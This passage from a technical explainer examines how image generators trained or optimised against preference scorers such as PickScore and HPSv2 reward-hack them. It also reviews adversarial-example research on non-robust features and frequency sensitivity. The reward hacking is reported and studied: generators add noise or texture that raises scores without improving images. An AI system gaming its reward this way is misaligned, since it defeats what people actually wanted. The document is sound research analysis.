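In the white duck example, the optimisation pushed the generator away from its prompt. The scorer had no flaw to exploit, because average pixel value measures brightness accurately. Noise optimisation can therefore fail by exploiting the scorer's errors or by taking the generator outside the range in which it works, and a bad picture with a high score may involve both.

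z drifted much more slowly when the optimisation target was a scorer trained on human judgements than when it was brightness. But when Tang and colleagues optimised the LAION aesthetic score without their regulariser, which keeps z statistically similar to random noise, the images' HPSv2 and PickScore ratings fell.

Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Evolution Search*, applied noise optimisation to SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, with PickScore as the reward. They show four runs with the image and its score at every fifth step:

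| Step | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.81 | 23.46 | 22.53 | 22.85 |
| 5 | 23.63 | 24.97 | 25.26 | 24.34 |
| 10 | 23.82 | 25.54 | 26.05 | 25.36 |
| 15 | 23.82 | 24.43 | 25.69 | 25.49 |
| 20 | 23.96 | 25.10 | 26.07 | 25.92 |
| 25 | 24.22 | 25.56 | 25.88 | 26.54 |
| 30 | 25.07 | 26.83 | 25.57 | 26.64 |

The score rose by between 3.0 and 3.8 points in every run, going from 21.81 to 25.07 in the first. Ye and colleagues report that the images meanwhile developed unnatural noise in their fine texture and deteriorated badly.

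The score didn't always rise steadily. The third run made 90% of its final gain in the first five steps and peaked at step 20, and the second lost more than a point between steps 10 and 15. A gradient gives the direction of fastest increase only for a very small change, so a larger step can overshoot.

Four runs are weak evidence for a general claim. Ye and colleagues were presenting a competing method that searches the noise without gradients, and they chose these runs to illustrate what goes wrong with noise optimisation. They didn't have people rate the images. They also didn't remove the fine noise and rescore the images, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the fine noise and how much from changes in composition or colour that a person might well like.

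### Reinforcement learning and leftover noise

Black and colleagues' experiment with JPEG file sizes showed that reinforcement learning can teach a generator to make noise even without the reward gradient. This is harder to test with preference scorers, because the usual training procedure adds noise to the images before the generator has learned anything.

The procedure is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO adapt to flow models. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of images, and the scorer rates them. Each image's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the steps that led to above-average images more probable and those that led to below-average images less probable.

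This works only if the images in a group differ in ways that depend on the generator's choices. An ordinary flow model is deterministic, so the starting noise fixes the whole path to the finished image. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO therefore add fresh random noise at every step and remove some of the old noise to compensate. Wang and Yu (2025) show in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* that both methods remove too little of the old noise.

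A flow model expects its latents to be a mixture of (1 − t) parts image and t parts noise, with t falling from 1 to 0. Suppose that one step takes the noise level from t to t′, and let Δt be the difference between them. If σ sets the strength of the fresh noise, the noise level after the step is

√[ (t′ − σ²Δt / 2t)² + σ²Δt ]

This is larger than the intended level t′ whenever σ is above zero. With ten equal steps and Flow-GRPO's usual setting, the step from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves the noise at 0.415, a small error. The last step should take the noise from 0.1 to 0 but leaves it at about 0.08, so the final latents still contain noise and the decoder turns them into a visibly noisy image.

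The excess grows as the steps get larger. Training makes it worse because generating whole groups of images takes a lot of computation, so developers save time by using fewer, larger steps. Wang and Yu trained the generator FLUX.1-dev with six steps but evaluated it with 28.

Liu, He and Li (2026), in their survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, suggest that scorers may treat the leftover noise as "texture detail" and reward it. Wang and Yu argue more cautiously that noisy images receive inaccurate scores and rankings, which misdirect training. They don't score the same image with and without the noise, so their paper doesn't establish whether the noise raises or lowers the score.

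GRPO also limits the damage that a simple preference for noise could do. Every image in the group contains leftover noise, but subtracting the group's average score removes any bonus that all the images share. The noise therefore affects training only if it changes some scores more than others. This noise comes from the sampler rather than from optimisation, and it isn't in the trained generator's final pictures because Wang and Yu evaluate with deterministic sampling.

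Wang and Yu's fix, Coefficients-Preserving Sampling, builds each new set of latents from three parts:

(1 − t′) · predicted image + t′ cos(ηπ/2) · predicted noise + t′ sin(ηπ/2) · fresh noise

The setting η, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the noise is fresh. The squares of the sine and cosine add up to 1, so the combined noise level is exactly t′ for any η. At the last step t′ is 0, so no noise remains.

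Cleaner images led to higher scores. Training on PickScore with Flow-GRPO's original sampler raised FLUX.1-dev's score from 22.06 to 23.90, and the new sampler raised it to 24.25. The score of FLUX.1-schnell, a faster version, rose from 21.86 to 23.39 with the original sampler and to 23.78 with the new one. With HPSv2 as the reward, the new sampler raised the score from 0.304 to 0.377, compared with 0.364 for DanceGRPO.

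The fix didn't stop reward hacking, though. Wang and Yu acknowledge that a higher score didn't always mean a better image, and that the optimised images often had too much detail. In their samples, optimising for PickScore tended to add texture, while optimising for HPSv2 strengthened fine detail, light and shadow. The generator was trained on clean samples, so leftover noise can't explain the texture. It learned to add texture because doing so raised the scores. In these runs, Wang and Yu had also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the original generator, because it slows training.

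*PRECISE* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the standard sampler leaves excess noise, but finds a different fault in its replacement, Coefficients-Preserving Sampling. The replacement gets the noise level right, but it builds the next latents from the generator's prediction of the finished image. When noisy latents could still turn into several different images, the best prediction is an average of them, and building from that average removes some of the variety the generator should produce.

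PRECISE also holds the predicted image fixed during each step, but then calculates how much random variation the original noise process should leave. Zou and colleagues report that it reached the best scores of earlier samplers in 13.1% to 53.2% less training time. Raising PickScore and HPSv2.1 faster is useful only to the extent that those scores still track quality.

### How hard each method pushes

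Best-of-n exerts the least pressure, since it can only choose among images that the generator already makes. Each further gain in score also requires far more images than the last. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the highest score among 200 random images is on average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. This rises to about 3.2 for 1,000 images and about 4.9 for a million.

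In Ye and colleagues' experiments with SDXL, keeping the best of 200 images raised the average PickScore by 2.6 points, from 21.16 to 23.77. Their four noise-optimisation runs gained more in 30 steps, although each step takes more compute than generating an image because it also needs a gradient. If 2.6 points correspond to 2.7 standard deviations, the average for the best of 200 draws from a normal distribution, the four runs gained between 3.2 and 4.0 standard deviations. About one ordinary image in 1,400 would score high enough to match the smallest of these gains, and one in 30,000 the largest. These figures are rough because the prompts may differ in how widely their scores vary, and real scores may not follow a normal curve that far from the mean.

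So a very large random search could probably have found images with the same scores, but they would have been ordinary SDXL images without the degradation that Ye and colleagues saw. Gradient ascent isn't restricted to ordinary images, and if it runs long enough it can leave the generator's normal range, as it did with the ring.

Reinforcement learning can raise the score further than best-of-n selection, even without a gradient from the scorer. On FLUX.1-dev, Ye and colleagues' best-of-200 selection raised PickScore from 22.00 to 23.17. Wang and Yu's training raised the average image from 22.06 to 24.25, almost twice the gain. By the same rough conversion, that gain is about five standard deviations, and only one image in several million from the untrained generator would score as high. The prompts and settings weren't identical, but the gap is large. Each round of training favours only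 the better images in a small group, but it changes the generator's weights, so the next round starts from a generator that already scores higher.

The amount of optimisation pressure still doesn't determine what goes wrong. All three kinds of experiment used PickScore as the reward, but their results differed. Li and colleagues' distillation produced muted colours and no high-frequency noise, even with a very large β. Noise optimisation on SDXL produced unnatural fine noise, and reinforcement learning on FLUX.1-dev produced too much texture. Both the generators and the methods varied, so these experiments can't show which caused the different results. But a scorer that seems safe with one generator and optimisation method may not be safe if either changes.

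## Why would a scorer depend on features that people do not see?

Researchers have mostly studied this question with classifiers, and they still disagree about the answer. Part of the explanation is that an image has many pixels, so tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the network's output. It is harder to explain why training would make a network sensitive to such changes.

### Many small changes add up

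Goodfellow and colleagues start with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the products. Suppose a scorer works this way, with n inputs and weights that all have the same size m, though some are positive and some negative. An attacker may change each input by at most ε.

The best attack adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every input then raises the score by εm, so the total gain is

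n · εm

Now suppose the attacker chooses plus or minus at random. Each input moves the score by +εm or −εm with equal probability, so the average movement is zero. Each term has a variance of (εm)², and the variances of independent terms add up to n(εm)². The size of a typical movement is the square root of that, the standard deviation:

√n · εm

An aligned change therefore moves the score √n times as far as a typical random change of the same strength, where n is the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, or 150,528 inputs, so the ratio is about 388. To match an aligned change of one brightness step, random noise would need a strength of 388 steps, which is more than the 255 steps in an ordinary image's full brightness range. The ratio is lower when the weights differ in size, about 310 if they follow a normal distribution.

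Real scorers aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave almost linearly for small changes to the input, because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. Their experiments with handwritten digits fit this argument. One network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits. Training on digits with random noise only reduced the error to 86.2%, while training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

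The ratio of 388 also applies to a sensible scorer that averages the brightness of all the inputs. Brightening every pixel by one step moves that score 388 times as far as random noise does, but the score still changes by only one step in 255, and photographs differ in brightness by far more than that. A tiny change to an image produces a large change in score only if the scorer gives heavy weight to patterns that hardly vary from one image to the next. The linear argument doesn't explain why training would produce such weights.

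### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

One possible reason is that these faint patterns really do predict the right answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

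average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still predicts the label after an attacker has made the worst change δ that the budget allows:

average of [ lowest value of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can reverse its connection with the label. In an invented example, two classes of image differ in a measure of layout and a measure of fine texture, and an attacker can change either measure by 0.2:

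| | Layout | Fine texture |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of the two classes | +1 and −1 | +0.1 and −0.1 |
| Standard deviation within a class | 1 | 0.1 |
| Usefulness | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Usefulness under attack | 0.57 | −0.71 |

Either measure alone would identify the class 84% of the time. Nothing in ordinary training favours the layout, because training rewards correct predictions whether or not a person could see the features they depend on.

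Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real datasets contain such features by training networks on images that looked mislabelled. They made a small adversarial change to a training image, say of a cat, so that an existing classifier called it a dog. They then labelled the image "dog" and trained a new network on a whole dataset of such images. The table gives the new network's accuracy, in per cent, on ordinary test images with correct labels.

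| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, new labels set by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row gives the strongest evidence. Under the fixed rule, every cat might be labelled "dog", so a network that learned from the visible cats would label the test cats as dogs and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, while guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would score 10%. This means the network learned a good deal from the adversarial changes, and what it learned also held for unaltered photographs.

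A second experiment instead tried to remove the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues used a classifier that had gone through adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered, within a size limit, to make its error as large as possible. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the classifier's internal features matched those of the training image, then gave the result the training image's label. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way became partly resistant to attack.

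Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found limits to this resistance when they repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Under attacks of 3/255, the new network kept an accuracy of 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original photographs. At 8/255 its accuracy fell to 2.0%, while a network that was itself adversarially trained kept 61.6%. Most successful attacks at 8/255 still relied on non-robust features, so the supposedly robust pictures had not eliminated them.

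The main result also holds outside everyday photographs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, a network that could learn only from non-robust features reached 59.2% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. An ordinary network reached 88.6%, and one with adversarial training, which relies mainly on robust features, reached 76.1%. When the researchers blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded the test images, the ordinary network fell to 24.9%, below the adversarially trained one at 45.8%.

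A similar reliance on non-robust features would help explain why scorers do well on ordinary test images but can fail on optimised ones.

### Some adversarial examples are plain errors

The journal *Distill* published several replies to Ilyas and colleagues in 2019. In one of them, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that seem to contain no useful feature. The attack pushed one network towards a wrong label while keeping ten similar networks, trained from different random starts, on the correct one. It fooled its target 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the resulting images fooled a freshly trained network, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. In the relabelling experiment, a network trained on these images classified only 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.7% for a network trained on images from the standard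 attack.

Nakkiran also trained a network that was vulnerable to small changes even though its data contained no fragile pattern. The task was to tell black squares from white ones, with slight pixel noise and a tenth of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a good classifier would withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels was fooled by changes of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data produced a robust classifier.

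In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the relabelling experiment needs adversarial changes. Wallace trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training images that it got wrong, and trained a second network on those unaltered images with the first network's wrong labels. The second network still scored 49.7% on the ordinary test. A network's mistakes evidently carry information about what else it has learned.

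In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that this information is the network's features, as they had claimed. If adversarial changes contained only one network's quirks, a second network could not learn anything from them that worked on new photographs. Nakkiran's images support this reply, because they were also labelled with one network's wrong answers, but a second network trained on them learned almost nothing about the true classes.

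Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, identifies a problem with the formal definition. Blending a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one gives a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, although nothing fragile in it predicts the label. Engstrom and colleagues concede this but add that such blends can't explain the fixed-rule result, because the attack would reverse only the useless part. *Robust Feature Leakage*, another reply by Goh, checked whether the attack had added robust features to the relabelled images. It found a small amount in the random-label set but no sign of them in the fixed-rule set. The 43.7% from the fixed-rule set is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% from the random-label set.

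By the end of the exchange, both sides accepted that some adversarial examples exploit useful features and others exploit errors peculiar to one network. Crawford and colleagues have since estimated how common each kind is. They ran the original and altered images through four more networks that differed from the target only in their random initialization. If these networks' outputs changed by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes, the attack had probably exploited an error in its target. On CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful attacks fell below this cut-off at a perturbation size of 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

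Errors specific to a single network are also less stable. Crawford and colleagues applied random crops, flips, small rotations and colour shifts to examples designed to fool only one network, and about 86% returned to the correct label, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time. Because a generator trained on a score has no limit on how much it can change an image, these results suggest that it would mostly exploit features that other networks share. However, this extrapolates from small classifiers, and the cut-off between the two kinds is somewhat arbitrary.

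### Does the 2019 account still stand?

Ilyas and colleagues attribute much of the weakness to the data. Later work attributes more of it to the network and how it learns.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides classification. They extracted robust and non-robust features from classifiers, made separate datasets from each, and trained networks on them by several methods. On Tiny-ImageNet, networks trained on robust features reached 88% of the accuracy of networks trained on natural images when they learned from labels, and 86% when they learned to remove noise, as a diffusion model does. For non-robust features, the figures were 65% and 14%. Li, Wang and colleagues describe non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one training method. The comparison slightly favours learning from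 labels, because the features came from networks trained that way. The results still suggest that CLIP, which learned by matching images to captions, may have non-robust features of its own.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute the weakness to how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features share neurons, which is called superposition. Each active feature then slightly disturbs the others. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so the disturbances stay small, but an attacker can activate many features a little so that the disturbances add up, as pixel changes do in the linear argument.

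In toy networks with 100 features and 20 neurons, attacks were more effective when features shared neurons more (greater superposition), and adversarial training reduced this sharing. In a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition only indirectly and could not vary it, so they could not test whether it causes the classifier's weakness. Their account is compatible with the relabelling experiment, because the features that interfere with one another are useful.

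*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) is the work closest to preference scorers, and it includes a test of CLIP at the full 150,528 inputs. Photographs typically have a similarity of about 0.3 to a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", and white noise has about 0.25. The researchers started from random noise and followed CLIP's gradient to produce images that had a similarity of at least 0.6 to the caption but still looked like noise. The method worked equally well for a caption of random letters.

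Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the region of images CLIP matches to a caption has more than 135,000 dimensions, while natural images of one kind occupy about 20. If the region fills nearly the whole space, every image lies close to it, and a small change is enough to reach it. The dimension count is probably due in large part to the method, because every sample began as random noise and the search stopped once the similarity reached 0.6, so the samples kept much of their initial variety. The similarity figures don't depend on that count, and they show that an image with no visible content can score twice as high as a real photograph on the type of network that PickScore and HPSv2 fine-tune.

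Non-robust features may also mislead a network on images that nobody has optimised to fool it. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered photographs. Only the adversarially trained classifier was right on 2,140 of them (4.3%), and only the ordinary one was right on 5,002 (10.0%). Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the first group, but about as many new images joined it. Any two imperfect classifiers will disagree on some images, so non-robust features can't explain all 2,140 errors. Still, the result is a reason to expect that features people do not see sometimes make a scorer misjudge ordinary pictures too.

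### Gradients that look meaningful

An ordinary classifier's gradient usually looks like noise, but after adversarial training it tends to follow the outlines and parts of the object. The invented example of layout and texture shows why.

The best linear classifier weights each feature in proportion to the difference between the class averages divided by the variance within a class. That ratio is 1/1 = 1 for layout and 0.1/0.01 = 10 for texture. The gradient therefore points mostly towards texture, even though the classes differ ten times as much in layout. Following it to make an image more typical of its class would mainly add texture.

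Ilyas and colleagues analyse this case for two normally distributed classes. Adversarial training acts roughly as if every feature had some extra variance. Adding 1 to both variances changes the weights to 1/2 for layout and 0.1/1.01, or about 0.1, for the pattern. The gradient now points mainly towards layout, because the pattern, which an attacker can easily reverse, has lost most of its weight.

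McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) saw the same contrast between robustified and standard networks in models built much like some scorers, such as the LAION aesthetic predictor. They took trained image networks, including CLIP, kept their weights fixed, and fitted a linear formula to predict how strongly parts of the human brain respond to a picture.

All the ordinary networks predicted the brain data about equally well, but changes too faint to see could push their predictions to extremes. Shuffled noise of the same strength had little effect. When the researchers altered a picture to raise the predicted response of a brain area that responds to faces, the changes made using CLIP were not visible. Changes made using an adversarially trained network had to be larger, and they made the picture more face-like. Fitting a new output to human data therefore did not remove the underlying network's weakness.

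This difference matters to anyone who uses a gradient to make images. In classifier guidance, a classifier's gradient nudges a diffusion model's unfinished image towards a chosen class at each denoising step. If the gradient points mostly at non-robust features, the nudges can raise the classifier's confidence without making the object any clearer. With a robust classifier, the nudges have to change something visible to raise its confidence. Kawar and colleagues reported in 2022 that robust classifiers guide diffusion models better. DRaFT and noise optimisation follow a scorer's gradient in a similar way, so a robust scorer would probably help them too.

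### From class labels to preferences

None of these experiments tested non-robust features in a scorer trained on human preferences, so applying the account to scorers is an inference. The training loss gives good grounds for it. Suppose a scorer could use a further feature f, which it has so far ignored. For one pair of images, the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the weight on f upwards by an amount proportional to

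(1 − p) · [ f(chosen image) − f(rejected image) ]

where p is the probability that the scorer already gives to the person's actual choice. If f is on average higher in the chosen images, training will tend to give it a positive weight. The formula contains nothing about whether a person could see f, or whether a small change could reverse it.

The factor 1 − p is small for pairs that the scorer already ranks correctly, so features that people do not see would be most useful for pairs that the visible features do not settle.

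A scorer may plausibly depend on traces that a particular generator leaves in its images. Suppose a dataset pairs images from two generators, and people choose the first generator's image 70% of the time because its compositions are better. If that generator's decoder also leaves a faint texture in every image, a scorer could reach 70% accuracy on these pairs by detecting the texture alone. An optimiser could then raise the score by adding the texture without improving the composition. Pairs from a single generator would not offer this shortcut. Similarly, a scorer trained on pairs in which real photographs usually win could learn to reward camera grain.

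Preference data may also make plain errors more likely. In Nakkiran's example, a network became fragile by memorising labels, a tenth of which were wrong. Preferences are much noisier, since annotators often disagree. A scorer trained long enough to fit individual choices could become fragile in the same way, although developers can stop training before that happens.

The two explanations can be compared by testing the same change on a second scorer. The change should raise both scores if it exploits features that the scorers learned from similar data or inherited from the same backbone, but not if it exploits an error peculiar to the first scorer. In the experiments on quality metrics, some changes caused errors in only one metric and others caused errors in more than one.

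## Why are high frequencies so often involved?

One explanation, proposed by Ye and colleagues, is that existing reward models are generally "hypersensitive to non-robust high-frequency features", so an optimiser that follows the gradient adds fine noise instead of improving the composition. Their evidence is the four PickScore runs in which SDXL images gained fine noise as their scores rose. Those runs don't measure how PickScore responds to each frequency, and the noise could also have come from the generator or the optimisation method.

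Their analysis of the generator complicates the claim. They added small disturbances of equal strength but different frequencies to SDXL's starting noise, for 100 prompts, and measured how much the output changed. The effect fell steadily as the frequency rose. Denoising shrinks a disturbance until the image begins to emerge from the noise at that frequency, and this happens earliest at low frequencies, where images have most of their power. Ye and colleagues predict that

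effect of a disturbance at frequency f ∝ f^(−β/2)

where β describes how quickly the power of the latents falls as frequency rises. They measured it at about 1.29 for SDXL.

Noise optimisation passes through this filter twice, because the gradient goes back through the generator and the resulting change comes forward through it. In a linear approximation, the two passes together scale the change at each frequency f by f^(−1.29). If PickScore's gradient were equally strong at every frequency, one step would change the image about 15 times less at 40 cycles across the picture than at 5.

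The fine noise would then require a gradient that is much stronger at high frequencies, as Ye and colleagues claim. But it could also appear because the noise-optimisation method of Tang and colleagues can adjust the noise added late in denoising, when few steps remain to shrink it. The method can also push the generator outside the range in which it works, which may produce the fine noise.

### Measuring the response by frequency

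A suitable measurement already exists for classifiers. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, start with the gradient of a network's output with respect to every pixel. A Fourier transform rewrites this gradient as a sum of waves. They then add up the squared strength of all waves with the same frequency:

P_k = gradient power at k cycles across the image / total gradient power

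They prove that transforming the gradient gives the same result as differentiating with respect to the waves. P_k is therefore the share of the network's local sensitivity that lies at frequency k. The method works for any differentiable network that outputs a single number, including the usual scorers.

Krishnamachari and colleagues averaged P_k over 1,000 images from each dataset. Ordinary networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, were most sensitive to middle frequencies, though a vision transformer was also sensitive to high ones. Networks trained on the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10 were most sensitive to high frequencies, and those trained on photographs of house numbers were most sensitive to low ones.

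No such measurement of ImageReward, PickScore or HPSv2 has turned up, although one may exist. In such a measurement, even a network equally sensitive to every wave would have a P_k that rises with k over most of the range, because there are more distinct waves at high frequencies than at low ones. P_k is also only a share, so it can't show whether a network is more sensitive than a person.

*Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (2025) provides the closest evidence. It compares human vision with image networks, including OpenCLIP, an open version of the type of model that PickScore and HPSv2 fine-tune. The networks tended to be less sensitive than people to low contrast, and their responses varied irregularly with frequency. This is some evidence against the networks being hypersensitive in general. But a network can respond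 weakly to a standard test pattern and strongly to one that follows its gradient, and the networks compared had not been trained on preferences.

### Photographs contain little fine detail

The usual explanation for a high-frequency weakness starts with the training images. The power of a natural image falls roughly as 1/f², where f is spatial frequency, and Ye and colleagues fitted an exponent of 2.05 to a photograph. A pattern with ten times the frequency therefore has about a hundredth of the power and a tenth of the amplitude. Random pixel noise has the same power at every frequency, so even weak noise can exceed the photograph's content at high frequencies.

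Suppose a linear scorer uses patterns at 10 and 100 cycles, and both contribute equally to score differences between photographs. The finer pattern is ten times weaker in the photographs, so its weight must be ten times larger. If an optimiser adds both patterns at equal strength, the finer one raises the score ten times as much.

However, low power at high frequencies doesn't force a model to give them large weights. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) conclude nearly the opposite, that a network can more easily learn to ignore high frequencies because natural images have most of their content at low ones. Gradient descent also changes a weight in proportion to the strength of the pattern it multiplies, so the weight for a faint pattern stays close to its initial value. Weak power can therefore explain why training fails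 to correct an excessive weight at high frequencies, but not where the excess came from. In a scorer, the excess may come from the backbone.

Preference data also consist largely of generated images, whose fine detail can differ from that of photographs. In *Spectral Distribution Aware Image Generation*, Jung and Keuper (2020) found that power rises sharply at the highest frequencies in StyleGAN2 faces. A simple classifier given only each image's power at every frequency separated these faces from real photographs with 99.1% accuracy on its training images. They trace such errors to how generators enlarge small grids. Doubling the grid by inserting zeros copies the old frequencies into the new upper half of the range, and the copy stays unless the network smooths it away.

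Most preference data uses images from diffusion models, a newer type of generator than StyleGAN2. If diffusion models leave traces similar to StyleGAN2's, a scorer could use them as a shortcut, but these traces would still be much weaker than the noise that optimisation sometimes produces.

### What annotators miss and what they never see

People are poor at seeing very fine, low-contrast patterns. If two images differ only in such a pattern, an annotator can't tell which is better, so training on the annotator's choice doesn't teach the scorer to penalise the pattern.

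But this can't be the whole explanation. The noise was visible in the ImageReward student's images and in the PickScore runs, so an annotator would probably have preferred clean images to these. Preference data seldom include that comparison, because they mostly contain finished images from generators working normally. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on how people collect the data, not on a count of noisy images.

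The two gaps can reinforce each other. If a scorer has learned to give a small bonus for grain too faint for annotators to notice, an optimiser can raise the score by adding more and more grain. The score can keep rising even after the grain becomes visible, because the data contains no human choices against visibly grainy images.

### What classifiers do with fine detail

Fourier studies of classifiers show that fine detail can be useful to a network even when people can hardly see it. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on images that kept only the high frequencies. The images looked almost blank, but the classifiers still got more than 50% right. When the images kept only the lowest frequencies, which left just blobs of colour, accuracy stayed above 30%. These results fit the account of useful, non-robust features.

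In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split each of eight CIFAR-10 test images into a low-frequency version, which looked nearly the same as the original, and a barely visible high-frequency remainder. The network classified the remainders correctly and the normal-looking versions incorrectly. The researchers chose these eight images to illustrate the effect, so the images don't show how common it is.

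In a broader test, they trained networks on only the low or only the high frequencies of each image and tested them on whole images. With the split at 12 cycles, training on low frequencies gave 75.2% accuracy and training on high frequencies gave 10.0%, the same as guessing. Yin and colleagues' higher figure of 50% on ImageNet came from test images that were also filtered. A network trained only on fine detail may fail on whole images because they contain strong low-frequency content that was missing from its training images.

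Wang, Wu and colleagues also tracked what networks learned during training. With correct labels, a network learned low-frequency patterns first and high-frequency ones later. With shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, it learned low-frequency patterns no more readily than high-frequency ones. A scorer that memorises individual choices might therefore depend more on fine detail, though nobody in these studies tested that on preference data.

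Yin and colleagues measured sensitivity to different frequencies by adding one wave at a time to the test images. An ordinary ImageNet classifier got 76% of clean images right, but some waves reduced its accuracy to below 30%. It was vulnerable to all but the lowest frequencies. On a 224-pixel image, the waves' strength works out at about 18 of the 255 brightness steps, so they weren't faint. The published ImageNet sensitivity map stops at about 31 cycles across the image, while a 224-pixel image can hold 112, so much of the weakness it shows is at fairly low frequencies.

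### Why attacks look like fine noise

When Yin and colleagues attacked an ordinary classifier by following its gradient, the power of the changes was spread evenly across frequencies. They describe the changes as more high-frequency than natural images, which is true because the power of natural images falls steeply as frequency rises. But an even spread doesn't mean the network is especially sensitive to fine patterns.

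An optimiser with no preference for any frequency would still produce what a viewer would call high-frequency noise, because most of the waves that can make up an image have high frequencies. In a 224-pixel image, the maximum frequency is 112 cycles in each direction, and only one wave in 16 stays below a quarter of that, or 28 cycles, in both directions. If a change has equal power in every wave, about 94% of its power is therefore above 28 cycles in at least one direction.

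Some attacks add further fine detail because of how they calculate changes to the image. FGSM and I-FGSM keep only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, which turns smooth changes into abrupt ones. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, note that this moves some low-frequency information into high frequencies. Even when they restricted the gradient to certain frequencies, taking the sign moved some of the change to other frequencies.

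### Why no simple rule holds

Maiya and colleagues argue that the frequencies that matter in adversarial examples depend largely on the dataset and are not inherently high or low. Attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers were concentrated at high frequencies, while those on ordinary ImageNet classifiers were at low and middle frequencies.

Experiments that removed frequencies during training confirmed the difference. Removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on a smaller version of ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet itself. Removing most of the highest quarter had almost no effect except on CIFAR-10.

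Part of the disagreement may arise because the meaning of "high" frequency depends on image size. A 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image can't contain more than 16 cycles across its width, so its finest detail includes the outline of a wing or a wheel. On a 224-pixel image, 16 cycles is near the bottom of the range. Scorers take inputs of about the same size as ImageNet classifiers do, so the CIFAR-10 results are probably a poor guide to them.

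*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) finds that the frequencies in an attack depend on both the network and the data. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that attacks closely matched each network's P_k, as expected if the attack follows the gradient. When they trained networks to be sensitive mainly to middle frequencies, the attacks shifted to those frequencies too.

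Attacks can also succeed without any fine noise. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) describes attacks that change only the low frequencies. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) compared attacks on 299-pixel images with a budget of 16/255. One version used only the lowest 128 by 128 frequency components, 18.3% of the total. It did better than attacks restricted to high, middle or randomly chosen frequencies, even against an undefended classifier. An unrestricted attack was stronger on that classifier, but low-frequency attacks often beat it against networks with adversarial training.

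These smooth changes were visible at 16/255, whereas Sharma and colleagues considered the unrestricted ones imperceptible. Maiya and colleagues, who used 4/255 on ImageNet, report that low-frequency changes can be invisible. The different budgets probably explain much of the disagreement, though both groups judged visibility from example pictures. Evidently, changes within the same per-pixel limit can differ in how visible they are. An optimiser whose changes must stay invisible can therefore make stronger ones by using fine patterns. Ordinary generator training doesn't require changes to be invisible.

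The frequencies in a change don't fully determine how a network responds to it. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with random noise that had the same average power at each frequency as a fog effect. Accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, even though the network had become more robust to individual low-frequency waves. The arrangement of a pattern also matters, so "sensitive to high frequencies" can't completely describe a scorer's weakness.

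### What shrinking removes

All four scorers in the distillation experiment shrink images to 224 by 224 pixels. A full cycle needs at least two pixels, one light and one dark, so an image of this width can hold at most 112 cycles.
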